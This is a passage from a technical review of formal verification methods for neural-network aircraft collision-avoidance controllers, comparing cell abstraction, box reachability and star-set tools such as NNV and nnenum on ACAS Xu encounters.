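Their method first analyzes the networks alone. They divided the possible positions and headings into 74.1 million cells. Each cell covers one degree of heading, and the cells are smallest near the NMAC zone and on the approaches to it. For every cell, network and advisory, they used the open-loop tool ReluVal to check whether the network gives that advisory anywhere in the cell. These 14.8 billion queries produced a list of possible advisories for each cell, and the rest of the analysis uses only these lists.

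The labeling took 227 CPU-hours, or about 55 microseconds per query. Bak and Tran later completed a proof at the same two speeds in about a minute, using the larger ACAS Xu networks with rounded inputs.

ReluVal suits this job because its bounds are tight on small regions. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) had compared it with Reluplex on a textbook control problem, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. ReluVal labeled all 341,523 cells in 73 seconds, while Reluplex needed almost 16 hours. Reluplex also reported three actions that the network gives only at points just outside the cell. These extra actions disappeared when Julian and Kochenderfer tightened the numerical tolerance, which makes rounding errors a more plausible explanation for the doubtful property 2 violations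 from 2017. Testing 100 random points per cell missed one action.

With the lists complete, the analysis follows the cells through time:

1. At τ = 80 seconds, every cell counts as reachable, because aircraft at different altitudes can be anywhere relative to each other.
2. For each reachable cell and each advisory on its list, the equations of motion give a box that contains every position and heading possible one second later.
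3. Every cell that overlaps this box becomes reachable at the next step, with the advisory just given as its previous advisory.
4. The program adds the cells at the edge of the sensing range again at every step, because an intruder can fly into range at any time.
5. The steps continue after τ reaches 0. The proof fails if a cell in the NMAC zone is then reachable. It succeeds if the reachable set stops changing without touching the zone.

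The stopping rule makes the proof valid for all later time, because once the reachable set stays the same from one second to the next, it will never change again. For HorizontalCAS, the set stopped changing 115 seconds after τ reached 0.

The lists and the steps between cells form a discrete abstraction, a finite graph that stands in for the continuous system. The graph includes a path for every real flight, along with many that no real flight could follow, because if the aircraft could be in even part of a cell, the method assumes it could be anywhere in that cell.

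If both aircraft fly in the same direction at the same speed, their relative position never changes. But if the box computed from a cell extends past the cell's edge by even a foot, the neighboring cell counts as reachable, and a second later so does the one beyond it. In the graph, the intruder can therefore gradually approach the ownship and hit it. Because of this problem, Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety when they set the two speeds equal. They add that the method cannot in general guarantee safety if the intruder can maneuver as well as the ownship. In that case the danger may be real, since such an intruder could chase the ownship into an NMAC.

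### What the HorizontalCAS proof covers

Assuming exact turns and an intruder that flies straight, the analysis proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 ft apart once they are at the same altitude. The proof's listed rate for a strong turn is 3.5 degrees per second, whereas the HorizontalCAS table was built on strong turns of 2 to 4 degrees per second, averaging 3. If the program used the printed value, the proof applies to an ownship that makes strong turns somewhat faster than the table's average.

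To allow for inexact turns, Julian and Kochenderfer let the ownship's turn rate deviate from the command by up to δ and let the intruder turn at up to δ. Even a δ slightly above zero made NMAC cells reachable. They then computed a new table with a lower penalty for alerts and trained new networks on it. These networks make the ownship turn earlier, and they passed verification with a δ of 0.2 degrees per second, but they alert more often.

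To account for sensor error, Julian and Kochenderfer enlarged each cell by 5% of its distance from the ownship and used ReluVal to label it with the advisories possible in the enlarged cell. The labeling took about a hundred times as long as without sensor error, and the proof failed. Strong left and strong right were now both possible in many cells, whatever the previous advisory. The graph therefore contained flights that alternate between the two until they reach the intruder, much like the zigzag described earlier. Heavier penalties for reversing a turn might solve this, but Julian and Kochenderfer did not test them on HorizontalCAS.

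They modeled pilot delay by letting the pilot follow any advisory from the last few seconds, but they tried this only on VerticalCAS. There, the proof failed with a delay of three seconds and succeeded again with a rule against repeated reversals. So for turn commands, they proved safety only with perfect sensors, no delay and almost exact turns.

They also tested how close an intruder can be when the networks take over. The proof still succeeded when every intruder started outside a circle extending 11,600 ft ahead of the ownship and 2,000 ft behind it, but failed when the circle extended only 10,000 ft ahead. Decisions at longer range therefore don't affect safety at these speeds, and a later analysis could use much coarser cells there.

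In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) object that the method is not entirely sound because it computes the reachable states only at whole seconds, so two aircraft could pass through the NMAC zone in between. The objection is correct in general, but it does not overturn the 1,046 ft result. The aircraft fly at 200 and 185 ft/s, so the distance between them changes by at most 385 ft in a second. If they are at least 1,046 ft apart at two consecutive checks, they can't come closer than about 850 ft in the meantime.

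### Networks for small unmanned aircraft

In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020), Irfan, Julian and colleagues applied the cell method to ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small unmanned aircraft. They trained 50 networks on a table from an early prototype. Each network has five hidden layers of 30 units, and together the networks match the table on 94.4% of its 121 million states.

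Before closing the loop, Irfan and colleagues used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to test the networks alone against the stricter specification described earlier, that a network should give the same advisory as the table. They grouped neighboring grid points that share an advisory into boxes and required the network to give that advisory throughout each box. This leaves out the gaps between boxes, where the advisory changes.

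Whenever a box failed the check, they cut it into four and checked the pieces, repeating this until the pieces were small. They sampled 36,375 boxes, about 1% of the total, from the 45 networks that ever command a turn, and measured how much of the volume passed. Every network failed on some of the volume, with the median network passing on 99.66% and the worst on 67%.

Such failures may be harmless in flight, since the next decision can correct a wrong one. To check this, Irfan and colleagues labeled cells with ReluVal and followed them through time, as in the HorizontalCAS study. They fixed the ownship's speed at 186 ft/s and the intruder's at 142 ft/s. A first grid of 6.86 million cells took about three hours per network and was inconclusive because the computed sets were too loose. For the same networks and encounters, a finer grid of 34.6 million cells took about four hours per network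 and proved a separation of 1,000 ft when the aircraft reach the same altitude.

Irfan and colleagues also ran the analysis on the original table. The next table gives the minimum separation, in feet, that they could prove. In the columns headed "any altitude", the intruder may start above or below the ownship. In the columns headed "same altitude", both aircraft are at the same altitude when the intruder comes into range.

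| Turn-rate error δ (°/s) | Lookup table, any altitude | Networks, any altitude | Lookup table, same altitude | Networks, same altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 781 | 1,000 | 2,756 | 2,601 |
| 0.1 | 410 | 819 | 1,789 | 2,545 |
| 0.2 | 280 | 475 | 1,778 | 2,438 |
| 0.3 | not reported | not reported | 541 | 993 |
| 0.4 | not reported | not reported | 485 | 922 |
| 0.5 | not reported | not reported | 460 | 820 |

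The networks do better than the table in every case except the same-altitude start with exact turns. Irfan and colleagues take this as a sign that compressing the table does not reduce safety. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because these are only the distances the analysis can guarantee, and the aircraft may stay much farther apart. The table's lower numbers could mean that aircraft following it come closer, or only that the cells capture its behavior less tightly. Irfan and colleagues also point out that a value below 500 ft means only "unknown".

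Their conclusion that the networks will not reach a collision state is also broader than the proof. The prototype table has six ownship speeds and twelve intruder speeds, and the proof covers one of the 72 combinations. The proof also uses 3.5 degrees per second for a strong turn, although a strong advisory in this system commands 3 degrees per second.

### ACAS Xu from 8,000 feet

Clavière and colleagues, from the avionics company Collins Aerospace and two French aerospace institutes, analyzed the actual ACAS Xu networks. They verified the whole loop because aviation certification standards require a complete specification for each piece of software, and a network trained on examples has none. The requirement that two aircraft must not collide is easy to state, but it applies to the whole system.

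They assume that both aircraft are at the same altitude, so the analysis uses only five of the 45 networks. The intruder first appears on a circle of 8,000 ft radius around the ownship, on any heading that takes it into the circle. The ownship flies at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s, and the initial advisory is "clear of conflict". The analysis ends when the intruder leaves the circle, or after 20 seconds at the latest. The model also allows for computing time by having each advisory take effect one second after the network receives the state at the start of a control period.

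The 8,000 ft range is a modeling choice that Clavière and colleagues call reasonable for the sensors. The networks were trained on distances up to 60,760 ft. The shorter range makes the computation manageable but leaves the ownship little time, since the aircraft meet after 6.2 seconds in a head-on encounter.

The program follows boxes forward from the starting states instead of labeling every cell in advance, so it spends no time on situations that never arise. Each box has an interval for each variable and one current command. In each control period, the program moves the boxes, finds the next commands and limits the number of boxes.

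Validated simulation computes a box that is certain to contain every flight from a given starting box, including the effect of numerical errors, whereas an ordinary simulation computes one approximate flight. The tool DynIBEX first finds a large box that no flight can leave during the time interval. It then computes a tighter box for the end of the interval, using a standard integration formula and a bound on that formula's error. Checking the large box for a possible NMAC covers every moment of the interval, not just whole seconds. The tighter box is the starting point for the next interval.

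In a head-on encounter, the distance between the aircraft shrinks by 1,300 ft each second, so a box covering a full second of motion would have to be at least that long. Clavière and colleagues therefore divided each second into ten intervals.

There is some doubt about the equations that went into this step. In slides from November 2020, Clavière and colleagues give the motion of the intruder relative to the ownship as

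x′ = −v_int · sin ψ

y′ = v_int · cos ψ − v_own

ψ′ = −u

The y axis points along the ownship's heading, so the axes turn with the ownship. The first equation therefore needs an extra term + u · y and the second an extra term − u · x. Without them, the equations describe an ownship that flies straight and an intruder that turns the opposite way. The slides may have omitted the terms for simplicity, but if the program omitted them too, its results apply to that encounter instead.

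To find the possible next commands, the program uses interval arithmetic to convert each box from x and y to ranges of ρ and θ, then uses ReluVal to bound the five advisories' scores. An advisory remains possible unless another is certain to score lower. For example, if clear of conflict scores between 2 and 5, weak left between 4 and 7, and the rest above 8, the next command may be clear of conflict or weak left. The program then continues with a copy of the box for each possible command.

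The number of boxes could grow fivefold every second, so the program limits it by joining boxes. As long as there are too many, it takes the two boxes with the same command whose centers are closest together and replaces them with the smallest box that contains both. The computing time therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the flight.

Boxes with different commands cannot be joined, because the command determines which network runs next. The lowest workable limit is therefore five boxes, one per advisory, which is the limit Clavière and colleagues used. It is also the least precise, because once flights that turned left and flights that turned right have both returned to clear of conflict, a single box has to cover both groups and every state between them.

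Clavière and colleagues divided the circle of starting positions into 629 arcs of 80 ft and the intruder's headings into 316 ranges of 0.01 radians, which makes 198,764 starting cells. They did this because a single box around all the starting positions would include the center of the circle, where the ownship is. If the analysis failed for a cell, the program halved it in x, y and heading and tried the eight pieces separately. It split any failed piece one more time, but no further. Each piece counts toward the result in proportion to its size, so a cell with six of its eight pieces proved counts as 75% proved.

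The computation took about 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores and proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. That share was only about 75% where the intruder approached from the front left or front right, and between 85% and 100% elsewhere. Those two regions also took the longest, about 50,000 seconds for each 500 ft of the circle, compared with 1,000 seconds or less in other places.

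### The unproved 9.7 percent

Clavière and colleagues do not claim that the unproved starting states lead to collisions, which their method could not show. They propose using the map of these states to hand an aircraft over to a more robust controller when an encounter begins in one of them, or to choose where to generate extra training data. They also suggest that the networks may be weaker against intruders from the left or right than against those straight ahead.

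Some of the unproved states certainly end in an NMAC. One example is an intruder exactly head-on at 8,000 ft. The ownship flies straight for the first second because the first new advisory has not yet taken effect. Even if it then makes a strong turn and holds it, the aircraft pass about 485 ft apart under the Dubins model, less than the required 500 ft. No network could do better with these commands. Such cases are rare, because if the intruder's track is offset by only about 15 ft, turning away from it gives the ownship the required separation.

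Loose bounds probably account for most of the 9.7% of starting states left unproved. A rough calculation from the same geometry gives an NMAC from only about 3% of starting states if the ownship never turns. If every unproved state did lead to an NMAC, the networks would cause about three times as many as flying straight. Bak and Tran later found that the networks do sometimes turn into an intruder's path at other speeds, but so many failures would be hard to reconcile with the simulations in which the networks did as well as the table.

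The low coverage on the left and right has a similar explanation. An intruder on a collision course from 45 degrees off the nose takes 9.6 seconds to reach the ownship, compared with 6.2 seconds from straight ahead. The boxes go through more decisions and joins in that time, and each one can loosen them. A larger share of headings from those directions also leads to a close pass. The proofs can therefore fail more often there even if the networks perform no worse.

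A later comparison also points to imprecise bounds. Clavière, Altieri-Sambartolomé and colleagues (2022), in *Etude comparative des méthodes pour la vérification des systèmes cyber-physiques*, tested the program, by then named SAMBA, against NNV and one other tool on ACAS Xu and two simpler systems. They describe SAMBA's sets as less precise than those of NNV, which uses star sets among other shapes. At least one of the tools solved 97.3% of the 225 problems, but these started from small regions around chosen states and did not cover a whole circle of intruder positions. NNV spent 95% of its time on the aircraft's motion and 5% on the networks, so faster open-loop tools alone would hardly have shortened its runs.

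Simulating flights from the unproved cells with the actual networks would take little computation and might find real collisions. Clavière and colleagues left this to future work.

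## Ten closed-loop encounters and the star-set method, 2021 to 2023

The analysis from 8,000 feet left gaps mainly because a box is a poor fit for the states an aircraft can reach. Five researchers from Vanderbilt University, Stony Brook University, the University of Nebraska–Lincoln and the US Air Force Research Laboratory analyzed the same networks with star sets, which fit more tightly. *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) checks whether the networks keep the aircraft apart in ten constructed encounters, all on or near a collision course, and does not try to cover every direction of approach. The 2023 journal version uses the same ten. Two tools, NNV and nnenum, proved all ten safe.

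Both aircraft stay at the same altitude, so only the five networks for τ = 0 run. The speeds are constant, the intruder flies straight, and the control period is two seconds.

### Constructing a collision course

If two aircraft fly straight and collide after T seconds, their starting positions and the collision point form a triangle. One side is the starting distance ρ. The other two are the distances the aircraft fly, v_own · T and v_int · T. The ownship flies straight toward the collision point, so the angle at its corner is |θ|, the direction of the intruder measured from the ownship's heading. The angle at the collision point is |ψ|, the difference between the two headings. The angle at the intruder's corner, φ, is what remains of 180 degrees. By the law of sines, each side is proportional to the sine of the angle opposite it:

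ρ / sin |ψ| = v_int · T / sin |θ| = v_own · T / sin φ

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues choose ρ, θ, v_int and T, and solve for the rest:

sin |ψ| = ρ · sin |θ| / (v_int · T)

v_own = v_int · sin φ / sin |θ|

In the encounter called Left Abeam, for example, the intruder is 43,736 ft away, directly to the left, and flies at 1,050 ft/s. In 100 seconds it covers 105,000 ft. The sine of |ψ| is therefore 43,736 / 105,000, or 0.417, so the heading difference is 24.6 degrees. The remaining 65.4 degrees is φ, and the ownship's speed is 954.6 ft/s. MathWorks, which makes the MATLAB software that NNV runs on, uses the same encounter in a tutorial on simulating the networks.

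There is no triangle when both aircraft fly along the same line. The ownship's speed is then v_int − ρ/T if the intruder is catching up from behind, v_int + ρ/T if the ownship is catching up with the intruder, and ρ/T − v_int if they meet head-on. (Both versions of the paper list the first formula under "Head On", which is a mislabeling.)

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues took the values of θ, v_int and ρ from short lists and combined them by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a few samples evenly over the range of each variable. The distances 43,736 ft and 87,472 ft are the diameters of the circles an aircraft flies in a strong turn and a weak turn, respectively, at 1,145 ft/s, the top speed considered.

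### The ten encounters

The ownship can start anywhere in a strip that extends 5,000 ft to either side of its nominal position and 200 ft ahead of and behind it. The intruder's position, both headings and both speeds are exact. The last two columns of the table follow from the other entries by geometry. The final column gives the share of the strip from which the two aircraft would have an NMAC if the ownship never turned.

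| Encounter | Where the intruder starts | Distance (ft) | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Heading difference | Collision after (s) | NMAC without a turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Left Abeam | 90° left | 43,736 | 954.6 | 1,050 | 24.6° | 100 | 100% |
| 2. Intruder Tail Chase | directly behind | 43,736 | 462.6 | 900 | 0° | 100 | 10% |
| 3. Right Gaining | 135° right | 43,736 | 100 | 200 | 20.7° | no exact collision | almost 0% |
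| 4. Left Gaining | 135° left | 43,736 | 204.9 | 600 | 31.0° | 100 | 14% |
| 5. Left Closing | 45° left | 43,736 | 362.3 | 300 | 13.6° | 437 | 14% |
| 6. Right Abeam | 90° right | 43,736 | 609.3 | 750 | 35.7° | 100 | 100% |
| 7. Right Isosceles | 67.5° right | 87,472 | 1,145.9 | 1,145 | 44.9° | 100 | 26% |
| 8. Right Closing | 45° right | 43,736 | 636.2 | 450 | 43.4° | 100 | 14% |
| 9. Ownship Tail Chase | directly ahead | 43,736 | 497.4 | 60 | 0° | 100 | 10% |
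| 10. Head On Collision | directly ahead | 120,000 | 600 | 600 | 180° | 100 | 10% |

Encounters 3 and 5 need more than 100 seconds because their intruders are slow. Each intruder starts about 30,900 ft to the side of the ownship's path and flies at 200 or 300 ft/s, so it cannot reach the path in 100 seconds.

Right Gaining also contains an apparent mistake. With the listed heading and intruder speed, the law of sines gives an ownship speed of 116 ft/s, not the listed 100. At 100 ft/s, the aircraft pass about 4,500 ft apart if neither turns, and only a tiny corner of the strip leads to an NMAC. If the tools used the listed ownship speed, this encounter barely tests whether the networks can prevent a collision.

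In most of the other encounters, too, the ownship would usually be safe without any avoidance system, because moving it sideways by more than 500 ft turns a head-on collision into a miss. The exceptions are the two abeam encounters, where the intruder is directly to one side. There, a sideways shift moves the ownship along the line between the aircraft, which changes the time of the collision but doesn't prevent it. In the remaining encounters, the proof mostly shows that the networks don't turn a miss into a collision. This is useful to know because Bak and Tran found cases elsewhere where they do.

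Only the last encounter has the aircraft flying in opposite directions. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues justify this by noting that the rules of the air normally assign different altitudes to eastbound and westbound traffic, so aircraft flying in opposite directions are at least 1,000 ft apart vertically.

Two encounters begin beyond 60,760 ft, the greatest distance the networks were trained on. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) state in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* that the system should advise clear of conflict beyond that distance. The published algorithm includes no such rule, but the head-on results are consistent with one. The ownship begins to turn after about 30,000 ft of flight, or 50 seconds, when the distance between the aircraft has just fallen to 60,000 ft.

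Manzanas Lopez and colleagues present their results as an improvement on those of Clavière and colleagues, who could prove only about 75% of the starting states when the intruder came from the front left or front right. But Clavière and colleagues worked on a harder problem. They covered every position on a circle and every heading into it, with 6.2 seconds to a head-on collision. The ten encounters cover ten narrow strips with fixed headings, and the networks have 100 seconds or more to act. The improvement probably comes partly from better sets and partly from the easier problem.

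Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say the encounters are not meant to cover all possible situations. Sheikhi and Bak proposed eight wider benchmarks as a next step. The simplest vary one or two quantities, such as the intruder's heading or the two speeds, and the last varies the intruder's position, its heading and both speeds at once. Sheikhi and Bak judged the last one beyond the verification tools of 2023.

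### What a star set is

A star set consists of a center c, some basis vectors v₁ to v_m, and linear constraints on the weights α₁ to α_m that multiply those vectors. It represents all the points

x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_m v_m, where Cα ≤ d

Here α is the list of weights, and each row of the matrix C, with the matching entry of d, is one constraint. For example, a square around the origin has c = (0, 0), v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), and constraints that keep both weights between −1 and 1.

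Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), used this representation because it makes the two operations of a ReLU network cheap:

- A layer's weighted sums have the form Wx + b. They move the center to Wc + b and each basis vector v to Wv. The constraints stay the same.
- A cut along a straight boundary adds one constraint. The condition h · x ≤ g on the points becomes (h · v₁)α₁ + … + (h · v_m)α_m ≤ g − h · c on the weights.

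Linear programming then gives the smallest and largest value of any coordinate, or shows that the set is empty because no weights satisfy the constraints. A polyhedron described by its faces can represent the same shapes as these star sets, but passing it through a layer requires slow conversions. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) report in *NNV* that their older polyhedron method timed out on most of the ACAS Xu networks.

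### One layer worked by hand

Suppose the inputs to a layer are two numbers a₁ and a₂, each between −1 and 1. The layer has two units, which compute

x₁ = a₁

x₂ = a₁ + a₂ + 2

and then apply ReLU. The input set is the square described above, with a₁ and a₂ as its weights α₁ and α₂. After the weighted sums, the star has center (0, 2) and basis vectors (1, 1) and (0, 1), and both weights still lie between −1 and 1. It is a parallelogram.

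The second unit needs no work. Its value x₂ lies between 0 and 4, so ReLU leaves it alone. The first unit's value lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU affects some points and not others. The exact method cuts the star where x₁ = 0 and treats the two pieces separately:

1. The piece with x₁ ≥ 0 gets the extra constraint α₁ ≥ 0 and otherwise stays as it is. It is a smaller parallelogram with corners (0, 1), (0, 3), (1, 4) and (1, 2).
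2. The piece with x₁ ≤ 0 gets the constraint α₁ ≤ 0, and ReLU sets its first coordinate to zero. The center remains (0, 2), while both basis vectors become (0, 1). The piece collapses onto the line segment from (0, 0) to (0, 3).

The exact output is the parallelogram together with the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1), part of which extends below the parallelogram. This shape is not convex, so the exact method needs two stars.

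The approximate method keeps one star. It introduces a new weight α₃ for the first unit's output and encloses the bend of the ReLU function in a triangle:

α₃ ≥ 0

α₃ ≥ α₁

α₃ ≤ (α₁ + 1) / 2

The first coordinate is now α₃, and the second is still α₁ + α₂ + 2. The result is a four-sided figure with corners (0, 0), (0, 3), (1, 4) and (1, 2) and an area of 2.5, compared with 2 for the exact output. The added region is a thin triangle that includes the point (0.5, 1.2). The layer cannot produce that output, because x₁ = 0.5 means a₁ = 0.5, which makes x₂ at least 1.5. If (0.5, 1.2) were a forbidden output, the exact method would prove the layer safe and the approximate method would not.

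A box around the same output would run from 0 to 1 in one direction and from 0 to 4 in the other, for an area of 4. The box does not capture that x₂ tends to be large when x₁ is. A star preserves much of this relationship because both coordinates depend on the same weights. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*, note that convex, linear constraints cannot enclose the ReLU function more tightly than this triangle does.

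The exact method can produce up to 2ᴺ stars for a network of N units. The approximate method always produces one, but each unit that could be active or inactive adds a weight and three constraints. In the 2020 tests by Tran and colleagues on property 3, the exact method settled all 45 networks in 1,371 seconds. The approximate method took 52 seconds but proved the property for only 29 of the 42 networks on which it holds. Zonotopes, which are stars whose weights have no constraints except the range −1 to 1, took 3 seconds and proved it for two.

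According to NNV's documentation, VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, any overlap with the forbidden outputs is a real violation if the stars are exact, but the result is "unknown" if they are approximate. Both methods are still in use. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) lists them with a third, the relaxed star, which allows an even looser approximation.

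### When one set gets several advisories

The star-set method had already worked for simpler controllers in closed loop. One of NNV's first examples was a cruise control network that takes the distance and speed of the car ahead as input and outputs an acceleration. The acceleration changes gradually with the inputs, so NNV can use the network's output star directly in the equations of motion.

With ACAS Xu, a tiny change in position can switch the advisory from weak left to weak right. In Ownship Tail Chase, for instance, the ownship goes around the slow intruder on the left if it starts more than about 2,000 ft left of the strip's center, and on the right otherwise. A set of states that straddles this boundary has two possible advisories.

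From then on, the two groups of flights need different equations of motion, because their turn rates differ, and different networks for the next decision. A tool that uses one set for both groups has to allow for every combination of state, turn rate and network, including those that no flight produces.

The tool must first determine which advisories are possible. Comparing the ranges of the scores, as Clavière and colleagues did, can keep some that are not. Suppose clear of conflict scores between 2 and 5 over the whole set, and weak left always scores exactly 1 more. The ranges 2 to 5 and 3 to 6 overlap, so weak left seems possible, though it never has the lowest score. With a star, a tool can add the condition "weak left scores no higher than any other advisory" as four linear constraints and check whether any choice of the star's weights satisfies them. None does here, so the tool can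 rule out weak left.

### Pairing each set with its own advisory

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues added a bookkeeping method to NNV that records which advisory belongs to which set. Its list starts with one set of states, paired with the initial advisory. In every control period, the program does the following for each pair:

1. It moves the set forward by two seconds under the paired advisory.
2. It checks whether the distance between the aircraft could be less than 500 ft anywhere in the set. If so, the proof fails.
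3. It converts the set to the network's inputs and rescales them.
4. It runs only the network that belongs to the paired advisory.
5. It finds every advisory that could have the lowest score, and adds one new pair to the list for each.

A failure in step 2 means only "unknown", even though the published algorithm sets a variable called "safe" to false.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues illustrate the benefit of pairing with an example in which every set has two possible advisories. Without pairing, the program keeps separate lists of sets and advisories and combines every set with every advisory. It has one set at the first step and two at the second. Running every combination at the second step could produce up to eight advisories, but only five different ones exist. The program then applies all five to every set, so the number of sets grows fivefold at each later step. With pairing, each set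 continues only under its own advisories, so the number doubles at each step.

| Control step | Sets without pairing | Sets with pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 50 | 8 |
| 5 | 250 | 16 |
| 6 | 1,250 | 32 |
| 10 | 781,250 | 512 |

Most of the 781,250 sets describe flights that cannot happen, such as an ownship turning strong right where the network's only possible advisories are clear of conflict and weak left. Pairing removes these sets, which makes the result more precise and reduces the computation needed.

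Pairing reduces the growth factor from five to the number of advisories each set actually allows, but the number of sets still grows exponentially, because any factor above one compounds. Ten steps cover only 20 seconds of flight. Most of the encounters run for 100 seconds before the collision point, which takes 50 steps. If the number of sets doubled from each step to the next, there would be 2⁴⁹ sets by the 50th, or about 560 trillion. Clavière and colleagues avoided this growth by joining boxes, which loses precision. Pairing alone never joins sets, so it does not lose precision in this way.

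The computation is feasible because the number of sets grows much more slowly in a typical flight than in the example. Far from the intruder, the advisory is "clear of conflict" for the whole set, so the number of sets does not grow. A set can produce two advisories only if it crosses a boundary between them, and small sets seldom do. How a tool keeps its sets small therefore matters a great deal, and NNV and nnenum do this differently.

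### NNV: small sets from the start

When a set allows two advisories, the published NNV algorithm continues with the whole set under each of them. Suppose a set is 1,000 ft wide, and the network advises weak left in only the leftmost 10 ft and clear of conflict in the rest. NNV then follows two sets, each 1,000 ft wide. In nearly all of the weak-left set, the network would not have commanded that turn. Both sets are as likely as the original to cross the next boundary.

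NNV limits the problem by dividing the starting strip into small parts in advance and analyzing each separately. It has to divide the whole strip this way, including parts where the advisory is never in doubt.

For the motion, NNV relies on CORA, a MATLAB toolbox that computes over-approximations for nonlinear differential equations using zonotopes. The model has nine equations. Six describe the positions and headings of the two aircraft, and the other three describe ρ, θ and ψ. With Δx and Δy for the intruder's position minus the ownship's, and a dot for the rate of change, the equations for distance and direction are equivalent to:

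dρ/dt = (Δx · Δẋ + Δy · Δẏ) / ρ

dθ/dt = (Δx · Δẏ − Δy · Δẋ) / ρ² − u

The motion is simpler than these equations suggest, because only the starting position is uncertain in the ten encounters. All the flights in a set have therefore received the same commands and have the same speed and heading, so a command shifts every position by the same amount. For example, two seconds of strong left at 600 ft/s move the ownship 1,198 ft forward and 63 ft to the left, wherever it started. The true set of positions keeps its size and shape, and CORA's computation goes into bounding ρ and θ.

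CORA does this in small time steps, each 0.05 seconds long in the 2021 version, or 40 per control period. Each step starts from the slightly enlarged set that the previous step produced, but the method can cover every moment between decisions as well as the decisions themselves.

This was too slow for the full strip in 2021, so Manzanas Lopez and colleagues gave NNV a starting square of ±100 ft in each direction, which has a hundredth of the strip's area. They also simulated the early part of each flight instead of verifying it, and placed the square at a later point where the advisory would still be clear of conflict for at least two more decisions. Those proofs therefore don't show how an uncertain starting position affects the earlier decisions. In the 2023 version, both tools started from the full strip.

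In the Intruder Tail Chase encounter, the intruder is directly behind the ownship, where θ jumps between −π and π. When the starting position was uncertain both sideways and along the flight path, NNV kept splitting the sets until it ran out of memory. The 2021 version therefore varied the starting position only sideways in this encounter.

### nnenum: splitting only where necessary

nnenum starts with the whole strip. At each decision it first runs a quick over-approximation of the network to see whether more than one advisory is possible. If there is only one, the set moves on undivided. Otherwise, nnenum switches to exact analysis and cuts the set into pieces that each get a single advisory. In the example with the 1,000-ft set, it would continue with about 10 ft under weak left and 990 ft under clear of conflict, although the exact analysis may cut these further at the bends of individual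 ReLU units.

Because nnenum divides the set instead of copying it, the pieces together cover no more than the original set. Each cut also makes later cuts less likely, because smaller pieces cross fewer boundaries. The number of pieces could still grow exponentially if the networks kept changing their advice over short distances, but it stayed manageable in the ten encounters. nnenum makes one other kind of cut, where an angle would pass from π to −π, to keep every piece's inputs in the range the networks accept.

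Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, found that the order in which the exact analysis handles the pieces affects how many problems it solves in a fixed time. Following one piece all the way to the output before starting on the next solved about 120 of 180 open-loop ACAS Xu problems within ten minutes each, compared with about 90 for an order closer to layer by layer. The gain came mainly from properties that fail, because the search can stop at the first violation. When a property holds, the tool has to examine every piece in either order, so the speed differs little, but following one piece at a time needs less memory for the pieces that are waiting.

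nnenum does not use CORA or the nine equations. It simulates flights from within each set using the original Dubins model, calculates ρ, θ and ψ from the resulting positions, and fits a linear approximation to them. A star can pass through a linear function exactly, so this step takes very little time. Bak and Tran later put the motion itself into linear form by replacing each aircraft's heading with its two velocity components. For a fixed advisory, the equations are then linear without any approximation, even when speeds and headings are uncertain. The conversion to distance and angles remains nonlinear.

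nnenum's approximation is more accurate for smaller sets. If an intruder is 43,736 ft directly ahead of the center of the strip, a linear formula based on that center gives the same distance for an ownship 5,000 ft to the side, but the true distance is 285 ft greater. For a piece that extends only 100 ft to each side, the error is about an inch and a half. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues point out that the cuts that separate the advisories therefore also make the linear approximation more accurate.

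They support this by showing that the computed sets look much like simulated flights. This is good evidence that the errors are small, but CORA's approach is stronger because it adds an error bound to the set. A strict proof with nnenum would need a similar bound. It would also need to cover the time between decisions, since in the head-on encounter the aircraft get 2,400 ft closer in each control period and the NMAC zone is 1,000 ft across. The analysis is unlikely to have missed a collision in these ten encounters for either reason, because the computed flights stay much farther apart than 500 ft.

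## NNV against nnenum: verdicts, run times and disagreements

In the 2023 comparison, NNV and nnenum both proved all ten encounters safe, each for the full strip of starting ownship positions, 10,000 ft wide and 400 ft long. nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter on average, while NNV took 140,819 seconds, or about 39 hours.

The flights behind these verdicts look sensible. When the intruder comes from one side, the ownship turns toward the other. In Right Closing, for example, the ownship flies straight for about 25,000 ft, until the aircraft are about 26,500 ft apart and a minute from collision. The networks then command weak and strong left turns for a few control periods, followed by clear of conflict. When the two aircraft fly along the same line, neither side is obviously better, and the networks tend to command right turns. In Head On Collision, they command only weak right turns. Manzanas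 Lopez and colleagues report that the aircraft always stay much farther apart than 500 ft, but give no minimum distances.

### The gap in run time

The 2023 paper concludes that nnenum is about four orders of magnitude faster than NNV, but the average times differ by a factor of about 820, which is closer to three orders of magnitude. Some encounters may have shown a larger gap, but the paper gives only averages. It also doesn't report what computers the tools ran on or how many processor cores each used. The number of cores could affect the comparison, because nnenum's project page, verivital's *nnenum*, lists parallel case splitting among its features.

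Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute the gap to NNV's division of the strip in advance and to its nonlinear equations of motion.

Neither is likely to explain the gap alone. If NNV spent 95% of its time computing the aircraft's motion, as in the French comparison of 2022, computing it instantly would have made NNV 20 times faster. The remaining factor of about 40 would have to come from following fewer sets, analyzing the networks faster or using more cores.

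### Two encounters with different flights

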